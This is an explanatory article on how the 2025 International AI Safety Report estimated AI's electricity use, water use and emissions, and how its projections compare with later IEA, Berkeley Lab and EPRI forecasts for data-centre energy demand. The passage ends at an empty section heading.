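# AI's electricity, water and emissions in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and how later forecasts compare

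## The report, and how computing turns into electricity, water and emissions

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, buildings full of networked servers. The servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and operators use more electricity, and often water, to remove that heat. Generating the electricity from coal or gas emits greenhouse gases. Electricity use, water use and emissions grow as companies train larger AI models and more people use them, but outsiders struggle to tell how much of the growth is due to AI, because the companies publish little about it.

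Section 2.3.4 of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarizes what experts knew about AI's electricity use, water use and emissions at the end of 2024. The full report covers the risks of advanced AI more broadly. Countries that took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 agreed afterward to support it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and the 96 contributors included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. An interim version appeared in May 2024 for the second summit, in Seoul, and the final version in January 2025, shortly before the third, in Paris.

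The report's writing period ended on 5 December 2024, too early for the environmental section to use at least one expected source, a US Department of Energy assessment of data centres' energy and water needs due at the end of that month. The report describes possible remedies, from carbon-free power to tradable energy budgets for AI, but recommends no policies and leaves the choice to governments. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

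Bengio's group judged general-purpose AI to be "a moderate but rapidly growing contributor to global environmental impacts". "Moderate" fits the small share of world emissions that comes from data centres, of which AI is only a part. "Rapidly growing" is based partly on what technology companies had reported for 2023 and partly on projections, which varied widely. Nobody had a precise figure for general-purpose AI alone, so the group used estimates for data centres as a whole and rougher ones for all AI, and assumed that the overall trend reflected the growth of general-purpose AI. They named the lack of precise totals as a main gap in the evidence.

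### From computing to electricity, emissions and water

AI's electricity use, water use and emissions start with compute, meaning the computing power and hardware that developers use to train and run AI. The most straightforward way to improve a model has been to train it on more data and enlarge it roughly in proportion. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. In a standard design, every parameter is used to process every piece of data, so doubling both the model and the data roughly quadruples the calculations needed for training.

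More computation takes more electricity unless hardware efficiency improves just as fast, which it has not. According to figures compiled in the International AI Safety Report, the computation used to train AI was growing about fourfold a year, while the energy needed per unit of computation was falling by about 26% a year. If both rates hold for the same systems, electricity for training roughly triples each year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Greater efficiency can also make calculations cheaper, so people run more of them and part of the expected energy saving disappears. Economists call this the rebound effect.

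A data centre also needs power for cooling and other support. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The 2025 report gives about 1.1 for the most efficient large sites, including many that run general-purpose AI, and about 1.6 for the industry average. An ideal value of 1.0 makes sense only under the standard definition above, although the report loosely describes PUE as a ratio between energy for computation and energy for other uses.

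Multiplying the electricity used by its carbon intensity gives the emissions. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, usually measured in grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilowatt-hour (kWh). It depends on the mix of power stations, so it varies by place and time of day.

Many data centres use water directly, by evaporating it to cool their equipment. Data centres also use water indirectly through their electricity, because water evaporates at nuclear and fossil-fuel power stations and from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. A data centre's indirect use is the share of that water attributed to the electricity it uses. Both direct and indirect use can be measured as withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or as consumption, which is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. At one Intel chip plant in the 2025 report,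 consumption was less than a fifth of withdrawal.

Three formulas put the chain together:

Total electricity = computing electricity × PUE

Emissions = total electricity × carbon intensity

Water consumption = (computing electricity × direct litres per kWh) + (total electricity × indirect litres per kWh)

For example, computing equipment that draws 100 megawatts (MW) all year (8,760 hours) uses 876 million kWh, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kWh and is the usual unit for data centres' yearly electricity use. The example uses a carbon intensity of 548 grams per kWh, the average that the 2025 International AI Safety Report cites for the electricity supplying US data centres. The water values, 1 litre per kWh direct and 2 litres per kWh indirect, are illustrative assumptions.

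| One year at 100 MW of computing | PUE 1.1 | PUE 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity | 0.876 TWh | 0.876 TWh |
| Total electricity | 0.964 TWh | 1.402 TWh |
| Emissions | 528,000 tonnes CO2 | 768,000 tonnes CO2 |
| Direct water consumption | 0.88 billion litres | 0.88 billion litres |
| Indirect water consumption | 1.93 billion litres | 2.80 billion litres |
| Total water consumption | 2.80 billion litres | 3.68 billion litres |

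The less efficient site uses 45% more electricity for the same computing, so its emissions are also 45% higher. Location can matter nearly as much. The figure of 548 grams is almost 50% above the US national average, which would put the average near 370 grams. At that level, the more efficient site would emit about 357,000 tonnes instead of 528,000. The 100 MW here covers the computing equipment alone. If it were the supply to the whole site, only about 91 MW would reach the computers at a PUE of 1.1.

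In practice, the values are linked. Evaporative cooling tends to save electricity but use more water. Dry cooling at a power station saves water but makes the station less efficient. Nuclear power is almost carbon-free, but a nuclear plant needs more cooling water than a gas plant, so a company that switches from gas to nuclear power can lower its emissions while increasing its water use.

The formulas cover only operational impacts, which come from running the equipment. They leave out embodied impacts, which come from making the chips and servers, constructing the buildings and later disposing of them all. Embodied impacts are harder to estimate because chip makers publish little about them. The formulas also leave out the networks that carry data between users and data centres, although these networks used about as much electricity as the data centres in 2022.

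### Training and use

A data centre's load can be training, which sets a model's parameters, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. A training run is a single large job that can occupy thousands of chips for a long time, whereas one request takes little energy but requests arrive in enormous numbers. The balance between the two affects what operators can do about emissions, because they can pause some training when the grid is under strain but can't delay requests in the same way while users wait for answers. Pausing AI work at peak times can cut its emissions by nearly 30% in some regions.

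Companies have disclosed more about training than about use. Meta and Google have each published emissions for training particular open models, but most developers of general-purpose AI do not disclose how much energy it takes to run the models they sell. The International AI Safety Report nevertheless cites "strong evidence" that use takes more energy than training. This is based on 2022 figures from Google and Meta, in which 60–70% of the energy for their AI work went to use, 10% to development (research and experiments) and "0–40%" to training.

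That last range looks like a misprint, probably for 20–40%, judging by the neighbouring figures. If use takes 70% and development 10%, 20% is left for training. If use takes 60%, 30% is left for training, or 40% if a company counts development as training. A share of zero fits none of these cases, and would be strange for two companies that train models all the time.

The age and scope of the numbers are a bigger problem than the misprint. They cover all the AI work of two companies in 2022, and general-purpose AI was only part of that. Some of the most detailed data are for a Meta system that recommends and ranks content, where preparing the training data took 30% of the energy. The line between training and use has also blurred since then, because developers now run finished models to produce artificial training data, and it is not obvious which category that electricity belongs in.

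Publications from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that using AI takes more energy than training it, but they add little measurement. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, says use is "increasingly regarded" as the main part of the operational footprint. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) puts use at 60% of AI's energy, but takes the estimate from another source. In June 2026 a United Nations University institute published *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a study by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026). According to the Australian Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*, they noted that billions of daily searches may together outweigh training. An expert commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI* said only that use "appears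 to consume as much or more energy". None of these publications gives a new company figure for the split between training and use, so the 2022 disclosures are still the firmest basis for it.

Use has probably grown a great deal since then. In a note written after the December 2024 cut-off, Bengio discussed o3, an OpenAI model whose results suggested that spending more computing power on each problem could overcome earlier limits. He said this could affect energy use, among other things. A year later, in the report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credited the same technique with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science, and reported that leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users. But developers were also training larger models during this time, and there is no public data on whether training or use grew faster.

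### The 2026 edition and the UN panel

The second edition, published in February 2026, has no section on the environment. After consultations, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright among the 2025 topics that this scope leaves out. The executive summary does mention energy, but as a bottleneck that might slow AI progress before 2030. The change of scope was not a judgment on the 2025 findings, which the writers neither corrected nor updated.

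They pointed to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for the broader concerns. The General Assembly established the panel of 40 scientists and other experts in 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members had contributed to the 2025 report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered energy and water only briefly in its *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July. The panel found that environmental impacts "are growing significantly and are heterogeneous". It named rising energy and water consumption, emissions, pressure on critical minerals and electronic waste, with disproportionate effects in the global South, and warned that rebound effects might cancel efficiency gains. These passages contain no estimates in terawatt-hours, litres or tonnes. The panel listed the environment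 among the areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, because standard measurement and reporting across AI's life cycle are lacking. Bengio's earlier group had made much the same complaint eighteen months earlier.

Readers can easily mistake other UN documents for the panel's work. The press called the study by Aczel and colleagues, which covers AI's carbon, water and land footprints at length, a "UN report", but it comes from the UN University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health. In June 2026 the UN chief asked the big AI companies to publish the full environmental impact of their data centres and to run them all on renewable energy by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026). At the COP31 climate conference in November the host, Turkey, launched an initiative on AI and global warming, according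 to eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026).

The panel plans shorter briefs on pressing issues, and the first possible subject on its list is AI and the environment. Its September 2026 brief, which appears in UNRIC's *Library Backgrounder Artificial Intelligence*, was about AI agents and the risk of losing human control over them. According to the panel's page for the *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

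## Why electricity projections differed so widely in January 2025

In Figure 2.10 of the 2025 report, projections of electricity use by US data centres in 2030 range from 270 to 930 TWh. The caption equates the 660 TWh gap with more than 10% of total US "energy use" in 2022. This must mean electricity, the word used in the main text, because total energy also includes the fuel that cars, boilers and factories burn, and is several times larger. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) cites 178 TWh for US data centres in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, which implies a national total of about 4,050 TWh. The gap is 16% of that total, so "more than 10%" understates it.

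The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives several reasons for the spread. Companies don't publish how much of their data-centre capacity goes to AI, so forecasters start from rough estimates of AI's share. The report cites 10–28%, which could mean 24 to 95 TWh based on its figures for 2022. Many forecasters then extend current growth without accounting for what might change it. A better algorithm could suddenly cut the electricity AI needs, and shortages of chips or generating capacity could slow growth.

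All of this made precise projections impossible, but much of the spread came from forecasters' methods. The review by Kamiya and Coroamă, an earlier version of which supplied the data for Figure 2.10, shows how those methods led to different projections.

### Three ways to estimate

Kamiya and Coroamă collected more than 100 publications from 2014 onward for an international programme on energy-efficient equipment. The global projections for 2030 ranged from 210 to 7,900 TWh, an almost 40-fold difference. Most of the forecasters used one of three methods.

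Bottom-up forecasters estimate from sales how many servers are in place, multiply by the power each one draws, add storage and networking, and multiply the result by PUE. For example, a million servers drawing 600 watts each use 5.3 TWh a year, or 8.4 TWh at a PUE of 1.6. For future years, forecasters project sales and efficiency. This method can show why demand changes, but the data are expensive and often private. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics, uses this method. IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) names the market-research company IDC as the supplier of its equipment data and calls the historical record "quite patchy and uncertain". *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton's earlier review of 258 estimates, also found heavy reliance on IDC. Two bottom-up models may therefore agree because they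 use the same supplier's data.

Top-down estimates start from electricity use that companies or governments have already reported. Kamiya and Coroamă, who prefer the term "aggregated totals", found that 60 large operators used about 200 TWh in their data centres in 2023. They scaled this up to 220–285 TWh by assuming that these companies made up 70–90% of the market for cloud and shared data centres. They then added 71 TWh for companies' own server rooms and 10–20 TWh for other sites, for a total of 300–380 TWh. The method works well for the recent past, but a total gives little information about what will drive future electricity use.

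Extrapolation extends an old estimate using a growth rate or a stand-in for demand. The figure of nearly 8,000 TWh is the worst case in a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler of Huawei, who multiplied projected data traffic by the energy used per unit of traffic. Traffic is a poor stand-in because a server's electricity use depends mainly on how much it computes. By 2020 Andrae had cut his "expected" figure for 2030 from about 2,970 TWh to 974 TWh, but journalists and researchers kept citing the old numbers.

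The factor of 40 is therefore partly due to differences in the studies' ages. Among the global studies from 2024 and early 2025 that Kamiya and Coroamă tabulate, projections for 2030 range from 405 TWh (the IEA's low case) to 2,100 TWh (the high case of the research firm Semianalysis). They still differ by a factor of five, which is a lot for a forecast six years ahead.

Better methods narrowed estimates of past electricity use far more than they narrowed projections. Kamiya and Coroamă used their own judgment to rate the quality of each study. The studies they rated low put 2023 use at 480–2,000 TWh, while those they rated high put it at 210–440 TWh. They also rated Semianalysis high, but its lowest projection for 2030 was 725 TWh. For the United States in 2028, the government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 325–580 TWh and Semianalysis projected 672 TWh, though both used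 detailed equipment data.

The top of the US range is less credible. In the review's table of US studies, the only 2030 total near 930 TWh comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which projected 800–1,050 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă gave this study a low rating. BCG apparently started from 325 TWh in 2024, while the Berkeley researchers estimated 185–230 TWh for that year, and assumed equipment runs at 85–87% of capacity. The next-highest 2030 total is 606 TWh, from the consultancy McKinsey. Without BCG, the gap in Figure 2.10 would shrink by about half, although Semianalysis's projection already exceeds McKinsey's 2030 total in 2028.

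McKinsey's figure also depends on how close to full power the equipment runs. The company projected 80 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, which would use about 700 TWh if it ran at full power all year. Its projection of 606 TWh is 86% of that. At 60%, the same capacity would use 420 TWh.

Forecasters were also revising their projections quickly. In January 2023 McKinsey expected 35 GW of US capacity in 2030. It raised its forecast to nearly 60 GW a year later and to more than 80 GW by September 2024. BCG more than doubled its projection in nine months. Any chart that combines forecasts from 2023 and 2024 therefore mixes projections made before and after the surge in AI spending.

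### Compounding and scope

Small differences in assumed growth rates compound into large differences in projected electricity use. The table takes two figures for world data-centre electricity use in 2022, 350 TWh without cryptocurrency mining and 460 TWh with it, and applies three growth rates to each for eight years.

| Growth per year, 2022–2030 | From 350 TWh | From 460 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 520 TWh | 680 TWh |
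| 15% | 1,070 TWh | 1,400 TWh |
| 25% | 2,090 TWh | 2,700 TWh |

None of these rates is outlandish. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that worldwide use grew by 8–13% a year from 2018 to 2023. If that trend continued, use would reach 600–800 TWh in 2030; growth of 20% a year would bring it to 1,100–1,400 TWh. Andrae and Edler's "expected" case works out to growth of only about 14% a year, but compounded over fifteen years. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting more than five years ahead.

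Projections also depend on their starting point, and the International AI Safety Report gives two for 2022. One passage gives 240–340 TWh for data centres and another 100–150 TWh for cryptocurrency mining. Another passage has data-centre demand rising from 460 TWh in 2022 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. The 460 TWh includes mining, although the passage doesn't mention it. The figure comes from an IEA report, and Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the original sentence, which covers "data centres, cryptocurrencies, and artificial intelligence". Kamiya and Coroamă give 350 TWh for the same IEA estimate without mining.

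The second half of the comparison is also misleading. The IEA's range for 2026 was 620–1,050 TWh, again including mining, so "more than 1,000" reflects only the top of the range. At the low end, demand would grow by about a third over four years.

Forecasters can also confuse yearly additions with totals. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that the AI chips Nvidia made that year would use 5.7–8.9 TWh annually, and that those made in 2027 would use 85–134 TWh. Neither estimate includes chips made in earlier years. Kamiya and Coroamă think the IEA probably mistook these figures for totals when it projected 90 TWh for all AI in 2026. They add up each year's chips and get 236–365 TWh by 2027.

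National figures have similar problems. The 2025 International AI Safety Report put data centres' share of China's electricity use at close to 3%, while Kamiya and Coroamă estimate around 1%. Some Chinese estimates may include 5G mobile networks, but their publishers don't explain what they counted clearly enough to tell.

### Grid requests and chip supply

Some forecasters add up requests for grid connections. A developer can ask several utilities to connect one planned data centre and then build it wherever power is available first. If three utilities each count the same 500 MW project, its possible yearly demand adds up to 13.1 TWh instead of 4.4 TWh. Developers may also drop a project. In Canada, according to Kamiya and Coroamă, data centres had 750 MW of capacity while proposals before regulators exceeded 14 GW, nearly 19 times as much.

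There is little evidence on how much double counting distorted the published forecasts. Kamiya and Coroamă write that one US study, by S&P Global Commodity Insights, which relied on utilities' forecasts, "may" include duplicates. They add that it leaves out projects whose developers had not yet applied. The study projected 355–385 TWh in 2030, in the lower part of the US range, so any duplicates in it can't explain the high end.

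The cost of chips gives a rough check on the highest AI projections. Using 100 TWh in a year means drawing 11.4 GW on average, enough to run 11.4 million of Nvidia's B200 chips at 1,000 watts each. At $30,000 per chip, they would cost about $340 billion. Kamiya and Coroamă concluded that 700–900 TWh for AI in 2030 would take more than $2 trillion in chips alone, which they considered unrealistic, and expected 200–400 TWh instead. They generously assumed that every chip runs at full power all the time, but they left out the electricity for cooling and the rest of the server, which makes each chip's real demand higher. Their ceiling also assumes about $1 trillion of investment worldwide and would rise if companies spent more.

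### What efficiency can offset

People who doubted the high forecasts could point to earlier false alarms. In 1999 two writers in Forbes projected that half of the US grid would power the digital economy within a decade, but by 2008 data centres used almost 2% of the country's electricity. The International AI Safety Report cites a later example, in which internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020 while data centres' electricity use rose only 6%.

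The period is wrong because their source, Masanet and colleagues' *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, published in February 2020, covers 2010 to 2018. Koomey, one of its co-authors, puts data center electricity use at 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018 in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) also dates the tenfold rise in traffic to those eight years.

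Computing output is a better measure than traffic. Koomey reports that the number of virtual machines running in data centres rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, or about 26% growth a year. For total electricity use to rise only 6% over the same period, electricity use per virtual machine had to fall by about 20% a year.

Some of that improvement was a one-time gain from companies moving their computing from small server rooms to large, efficient sites. Mytton notes that by 2023, 74% of servers were in cloud or shared data centres, so fewer remained to move. During the flat period, efficiency absorbed rapid growth in computing, but that period ended well before the 2025 report. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that data centres' electricity use worldwide rose by 50–80% between 2018 and 2023.

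On the other side, Bengio's group gives two yearly rates that together imply a tripling of electricity for training: computation grows fourfold, and energy per computation falls 26%. The 26% is a slight misreading of *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. That source reports that computation per watt doubles every three years, which means 26% more computation per watt each year but only 21% less energy per computation. With that correction, electricity for training grows 3.2-fold a year. With the 40% yearly efficiency gain in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), it grows 2.9-fold, so a yearly tripling is about right in either case.

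But it describes the largest training runs. The 2025 International AI Safety Report's chapter on capabilities attributes the fourfold growth to "flagship models". A company can triple the electricity for its biggest run partly by giving that run a larger share of its chips, so its total use need not triple.

Tripling every year is a poor fit for the whole sector. Estimates in the Kamiya and Coroamă review are consistent with AI using 40 TWh in 2023, with 30% of it, or 12 TWh, going to training. If that 12 TWh tripled every year, training would use about 26,000 TWh in 2030, nearly 80% of the world's projected electricity demand.

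Actual growth was much slower. Kamiya and Coroamă report an estimate by Google's researchers that the company's energy use for machine learning, the technology behind modern AI, grew by roughly 20–30% a year before 2022. According to figures cited by Mytton, the electricity use of AI servers in the United States rose from 2 TWh in 2017 to 40 TWh in 2023. That is about 65% a year, which is very fast but far from tripling. Comparing 4x with 26% does show that better chips alone can't hold down the electricity needed for the largest models, but it is a poor basis for forecasting data centres as a whole.

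It also leaves out better algorithms. Bengio's group estimates elsewhere, with more uncertainty, that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. Together with better chips, that would cut the electricity needed to train such a model by about 74% a year. Developers have mostly used such gains to build more capable models, so their electricity use has kept rising.

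The rebound effect could push electricity use up further, but the 2025 report treats two different claims about it as one. The report first defines rebound as a reduction in the savings from greater efficiency. It later states that efficiency gains have tended to increase total energy use, which is a much stronger claim. If each AI request needed half as much electricity and people made 50% more requests, total use would still fall by a quarter. It would rise only if requests more than doubled.

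AI had certainly become cheaper. In the report's example, the price of generating a million words fell from about $25 in 2022 to almost $1 in 2023 for models of similar ability. Price is only a loose guide to electricity use, since it also reflects competition and profit margins. If electricity per word had fallen just as far, total use would have risen only if people generated more than 25 times as many words. That could happen with a product this new, but the economic research behind the stronger claim concerned earlier technologies. The growth in AI use since then doesn't settle the question either, because people also use AI more when it gets better.

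## Electricity forecasts and measured use since the report

Bengio's group had been expecting a US Department of Energy assessment, which appeared on 19 December 2024, two weeks after their writing period ended. Congress had requested it in the Energy Act of 2020 as an update to a 2016 study. The assessment, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), covers US data centres from 2014 onward and gives scenarios up to 2028.

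Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) produced the estimates in the 2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report bottom-up from shipment data. Servers rarely run at their rated maximum power, so the team also had to estimate how heavily servers are used and how much power they draw while idle.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, according to Smith (2025), in slides also titled *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. That was 4.4% of US electricity and three times the 58 TWh used in 2014. For 2028 the researchers gave a range of 325–580 TWh, or 6.7–12% of the country's electricity, which implies growth of 13–27% a year. The range is wide partly because they set every uncertain value high for the top and low for the bottom, and they gave no central estimate. They stopped at 2028 because chip orders and construction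 sites can support a forecast for three or four years, Smith explained, but anything longer is "much more speculative".

### The IEA's projections

The IEA's first special report on the subject, *Energy and AI*, followed in April 2025 and covered the whole world. According to its chapter on consumption, *Energy demand from AI*, data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, after five years of growth at 12% a year. The IEA relied mainly on the industry's own near-term projections of server shipments, which it weighed against limits on supply.

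In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, use reaches 945 TWh in 2030. Almost half of the increase comes from accelerated servers, which contain specialized chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and mostly do AI work. Conventional servers contribute about a fifth, and cooling, storage and other equipment the rest. The agency extended the projection to 2035 in four cases:

| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035 | Share of world electricity |
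|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, stronger supply chains, more flexibility in where data centres go and how they get power | over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |
| Base Case | The industry's shipment projections, within expected limits on supply | about 1,200 TWh | about 3% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI and other digital services as in the Base Case, faster efficiency gains | about 970 TWh | 2.6% |
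| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 TWh | under 2% |

Better efficiency lowers the IEA's 2035 figure by about 230 TWh, while the gap between its Lift-Off and Headwinds cases is about 1,000 TWh. The IEA evidently considers the pace of adoption and construction much more uncertain than efficiency. But its High Efficiency Case holds demand for digital services constant, so it excludes any rebound effect.

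In an April 2026 update, the agency estimated that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, as the Base Case had implied. World electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Enlit World reports that the IEA expects use at these sites to triple to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025 and, given the 50% growth, a little over 100 TWh in 2024. They therefore accounted for about 50 TWh of the 70 TWh total increase in 2025, while use at all other data centres grew by only about 6%.

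These totals are all estimates rather than metered figures. The IEA (2026) describes the underlying company data in detail only for Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world total. The agency derived Amazon's share from figures on water, and it had no company data for 2025. The match between projection and outcome is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a match with a metered total would be, because the IEA estimated both numbers.

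The central projection for 2030 in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) is 950 TWh, close to the agency's 2025 projection. Reaching that from 485 TWh requires growth of about 14% a year, so the projection assumes a slowdown from the 17% of 2025. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026, but money was no longer the only limit on growth. The IEA found that bottlenecks in energy equipment and advanced chips had tightened, and it expected a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a blog post by a peer reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines.

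These shortages make the fastest near-term growth less likely. In its 2025 Lift-Off case, the agency projected that the 2024 total would triple by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. According to the same blog post, the only significant revision was to lower the projection for the early years of that case. The IEA sees more potential for higher electricity use after 2030, if investment clears the bottlenecks and people quickly take up energy-intensive uses of AI.

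### The forecast of 1,000 TWh by 2026

The International AI Safety Report quoted an estimate that data centres would need more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. Full figures for the year don't exist yet, but the estimate was clearly far too high for data centres alone. Another year of 17% growth would bring their use to about 570 TWh. In April 2026, the IEA projected that they would still be using slightly less than 1,000 TWh in 2030.

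The original IEA figure also included cryptocurrency mining, which the 485 TWh leaves out. If mining still uses the 100–150 TWh that the 2025 report gave for 2022, the comparable total for 2026 is about 670–720 TWh, roughly 30% below 1,000 TWh. To reach 1,000 TWh, data centres would have had to increase their use by at least 75% in a single year.

The figure falls near the bottom of the IEA's full range of 620–1,050 TWh, so the agency's forecast was reasonable, though its middle estimate was a little high.

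### Why total use rose while each task took less

The IEA reports that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. A query to a leading chatbot now uses about 0.34 watt-hours, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres use.

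Growth in the number of users doesn't by itself explain why total electricity use rose while the energy per task fell. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. If three times as many people each did the same tasks as before, and each task took a tenth of the energy, the electricity used for those tasks would fall by 70%. People must also have been using AI more often, or for more demanding work.

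Demanding tasks probably matter most to total energy use. Generating video, reasoning through a problem at length or running an agent, which carries out a task in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If 99 out of 100 requests are simple queries and one is an agent task that needs 1,000 times as much energy, the 100 requests together use about eleven times as much energy as they would if all were simple, which is enough to cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency.

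The mix of tasks is the least certain part of any forecast. The IEA found no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI, so nobody can tell how much of the growth comes from video, reasoning or agents. The estimate of electricity used per chatbot query is now fairly reliable, but it has become less useful because chatbot queries account for a shrinking share of AI's electricity use.

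The tenfold gain also applies only to AI tasks. About two-thirds of data centres' electricity in 2025 went to sites that are not AI-focused, and in the IEA's Base Case conventional servers' electricity use grows by 9% a year. Training also adds to the total, although the agency now says the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference". The 2022 company figures behind the 2025 report could not support so firm a judgment.

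### Higher and lower forecasts for the United States

In the IEA's 2025 Base Case, US data centres use about 430 TWh in 2030, about 240 TWh more than in 2024. That total is about a quarter of the way up the International AI Safety Report's range of 270–930 TWh. Carter, King and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* that more recent forecasts tend to be higher.

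The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, has compared its new scenarios with earlier projections. The chart in Scott (2026), *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, shows nine projections. Six are EPRI's own, three from 2024 and three from 2026, and the others come from the IEA, BCG and the investment bank Jefferies. BCG's projection of 800–1,050 TWh, which Kamiya and Coroamă rated low for quality, is higher than all six of EPRI's.

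EPRI nearly doubled its scenarios for electricity use in 2030 in less than two years. In May 2024 they ranged from 196 to 404 TWh, according to POWER's *The Big Picture*. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts the range at about 380 to 790 TWh as of February 2026, with the low end now close to the previous high end. It attributes the increase mainly to a surge in projects that developers had announced or started to build.

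| US data centres in 2030 | Projection | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | 270–930 TWh | Several published forecasts |
| IEA, April 2025 | about 430 TWh | Server shipments |
| EPRI, February 2026 | 380–790 TWh | Projects under construction or planned |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | 649 TWh (521–843) | Server and AI chip shipments |

The Berkeley figure comes from Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, an update of the December 2024 study. Their central projection is 50% above the IEA's. The methods are much alike, and they attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. They use data up to November 2025 and assume that yearly server shipments will grow from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030. They also count AI chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for themselves,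 which the 2024 study left out. With these included, AI chip shipments grow from 7 million to 19 million a year.

Several assumptions could make this projection too high. It leaves out possible changes in supply chains and in the power available from the grid, the bottlenecks that limit the IEA's projection. It also assumes that all of the companies' own chips go to the United States, although Google, for example, rents out computing on its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. With 15% fewer AI chips in the United States, the projection drops to 578 TWh.

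The projection could also be too low. The team assumes that servers running finished AI models work at 20% of their capacity on average in 2030, and that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. If both values are 30% for the servers that run finished models, the projection rises to 782 TWh with the same number of chips. Of the changes the team tested individually, this one had the largest effect, and people outside the companies that operate the servers mostly don't know the actual values.

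The Berkeley laboratory's new estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, at the low end of the range in its first study, partly because suppliers shipped fewer GPUs than earlier data suggested. Its central projection for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the old range. Most of the difference from the IEA's figures therefore depends on what happens late in the decade, for which chip makers have few firm orders to report.

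The Berkeley and IEA projections are also hard to reconcile. The IEA's 2025 figures imply that countries other than the United States will use about 515 TWh in 2030. Adding Berkeley's 649 TWh for the United States gives more than 1,160 TWh, well above the IEA's updated world total of 950 TWh. Either the United States will use less than Berkeley projects, the IEA's world total is too low, or other countries will get a smaller share of the chips.

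The case for a smaller number is EPRI's low scenario, 380 TWh, which assumes that by 2030 developers finish most of the projects now under construction but only a quarter of those in advanced planning. Delays and cancellations, which are common, could produce this outcome without a collapse in demand for AI. EPRI also points out that new data centres take several years to reach full operation, and that their peak demand is typically well below the capacity their owners announce. Its figures include cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley team's definition excludes, so the low scenario would be even lower on that definition.

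The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, expects slower growth over the long run. It projects that servers will use 446–818 TWh in 2050, excluding cooling and other equipment, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). If servers use 60% of a data centre's electricity, the IEA's current average, the low end implies a total of about 740 TWh. The Berkeley team expects almost that much in 2030.

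The Berkeley projection is best read as what the chips would use if all of them had power, and EPRI's low scenario as what data centres would use if many projects are delayed. Given the shortages the IEA describes, use somewhere between the two seems most likely. Together, the full Berkeley and EPRI ranges cover 380–843 TWh, which is narrower than the January 2025 range of 270–930 TWh. The bottom of the older range now looks too low, since US data centres already used more than 200 TWh in 2025.

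### Local strain

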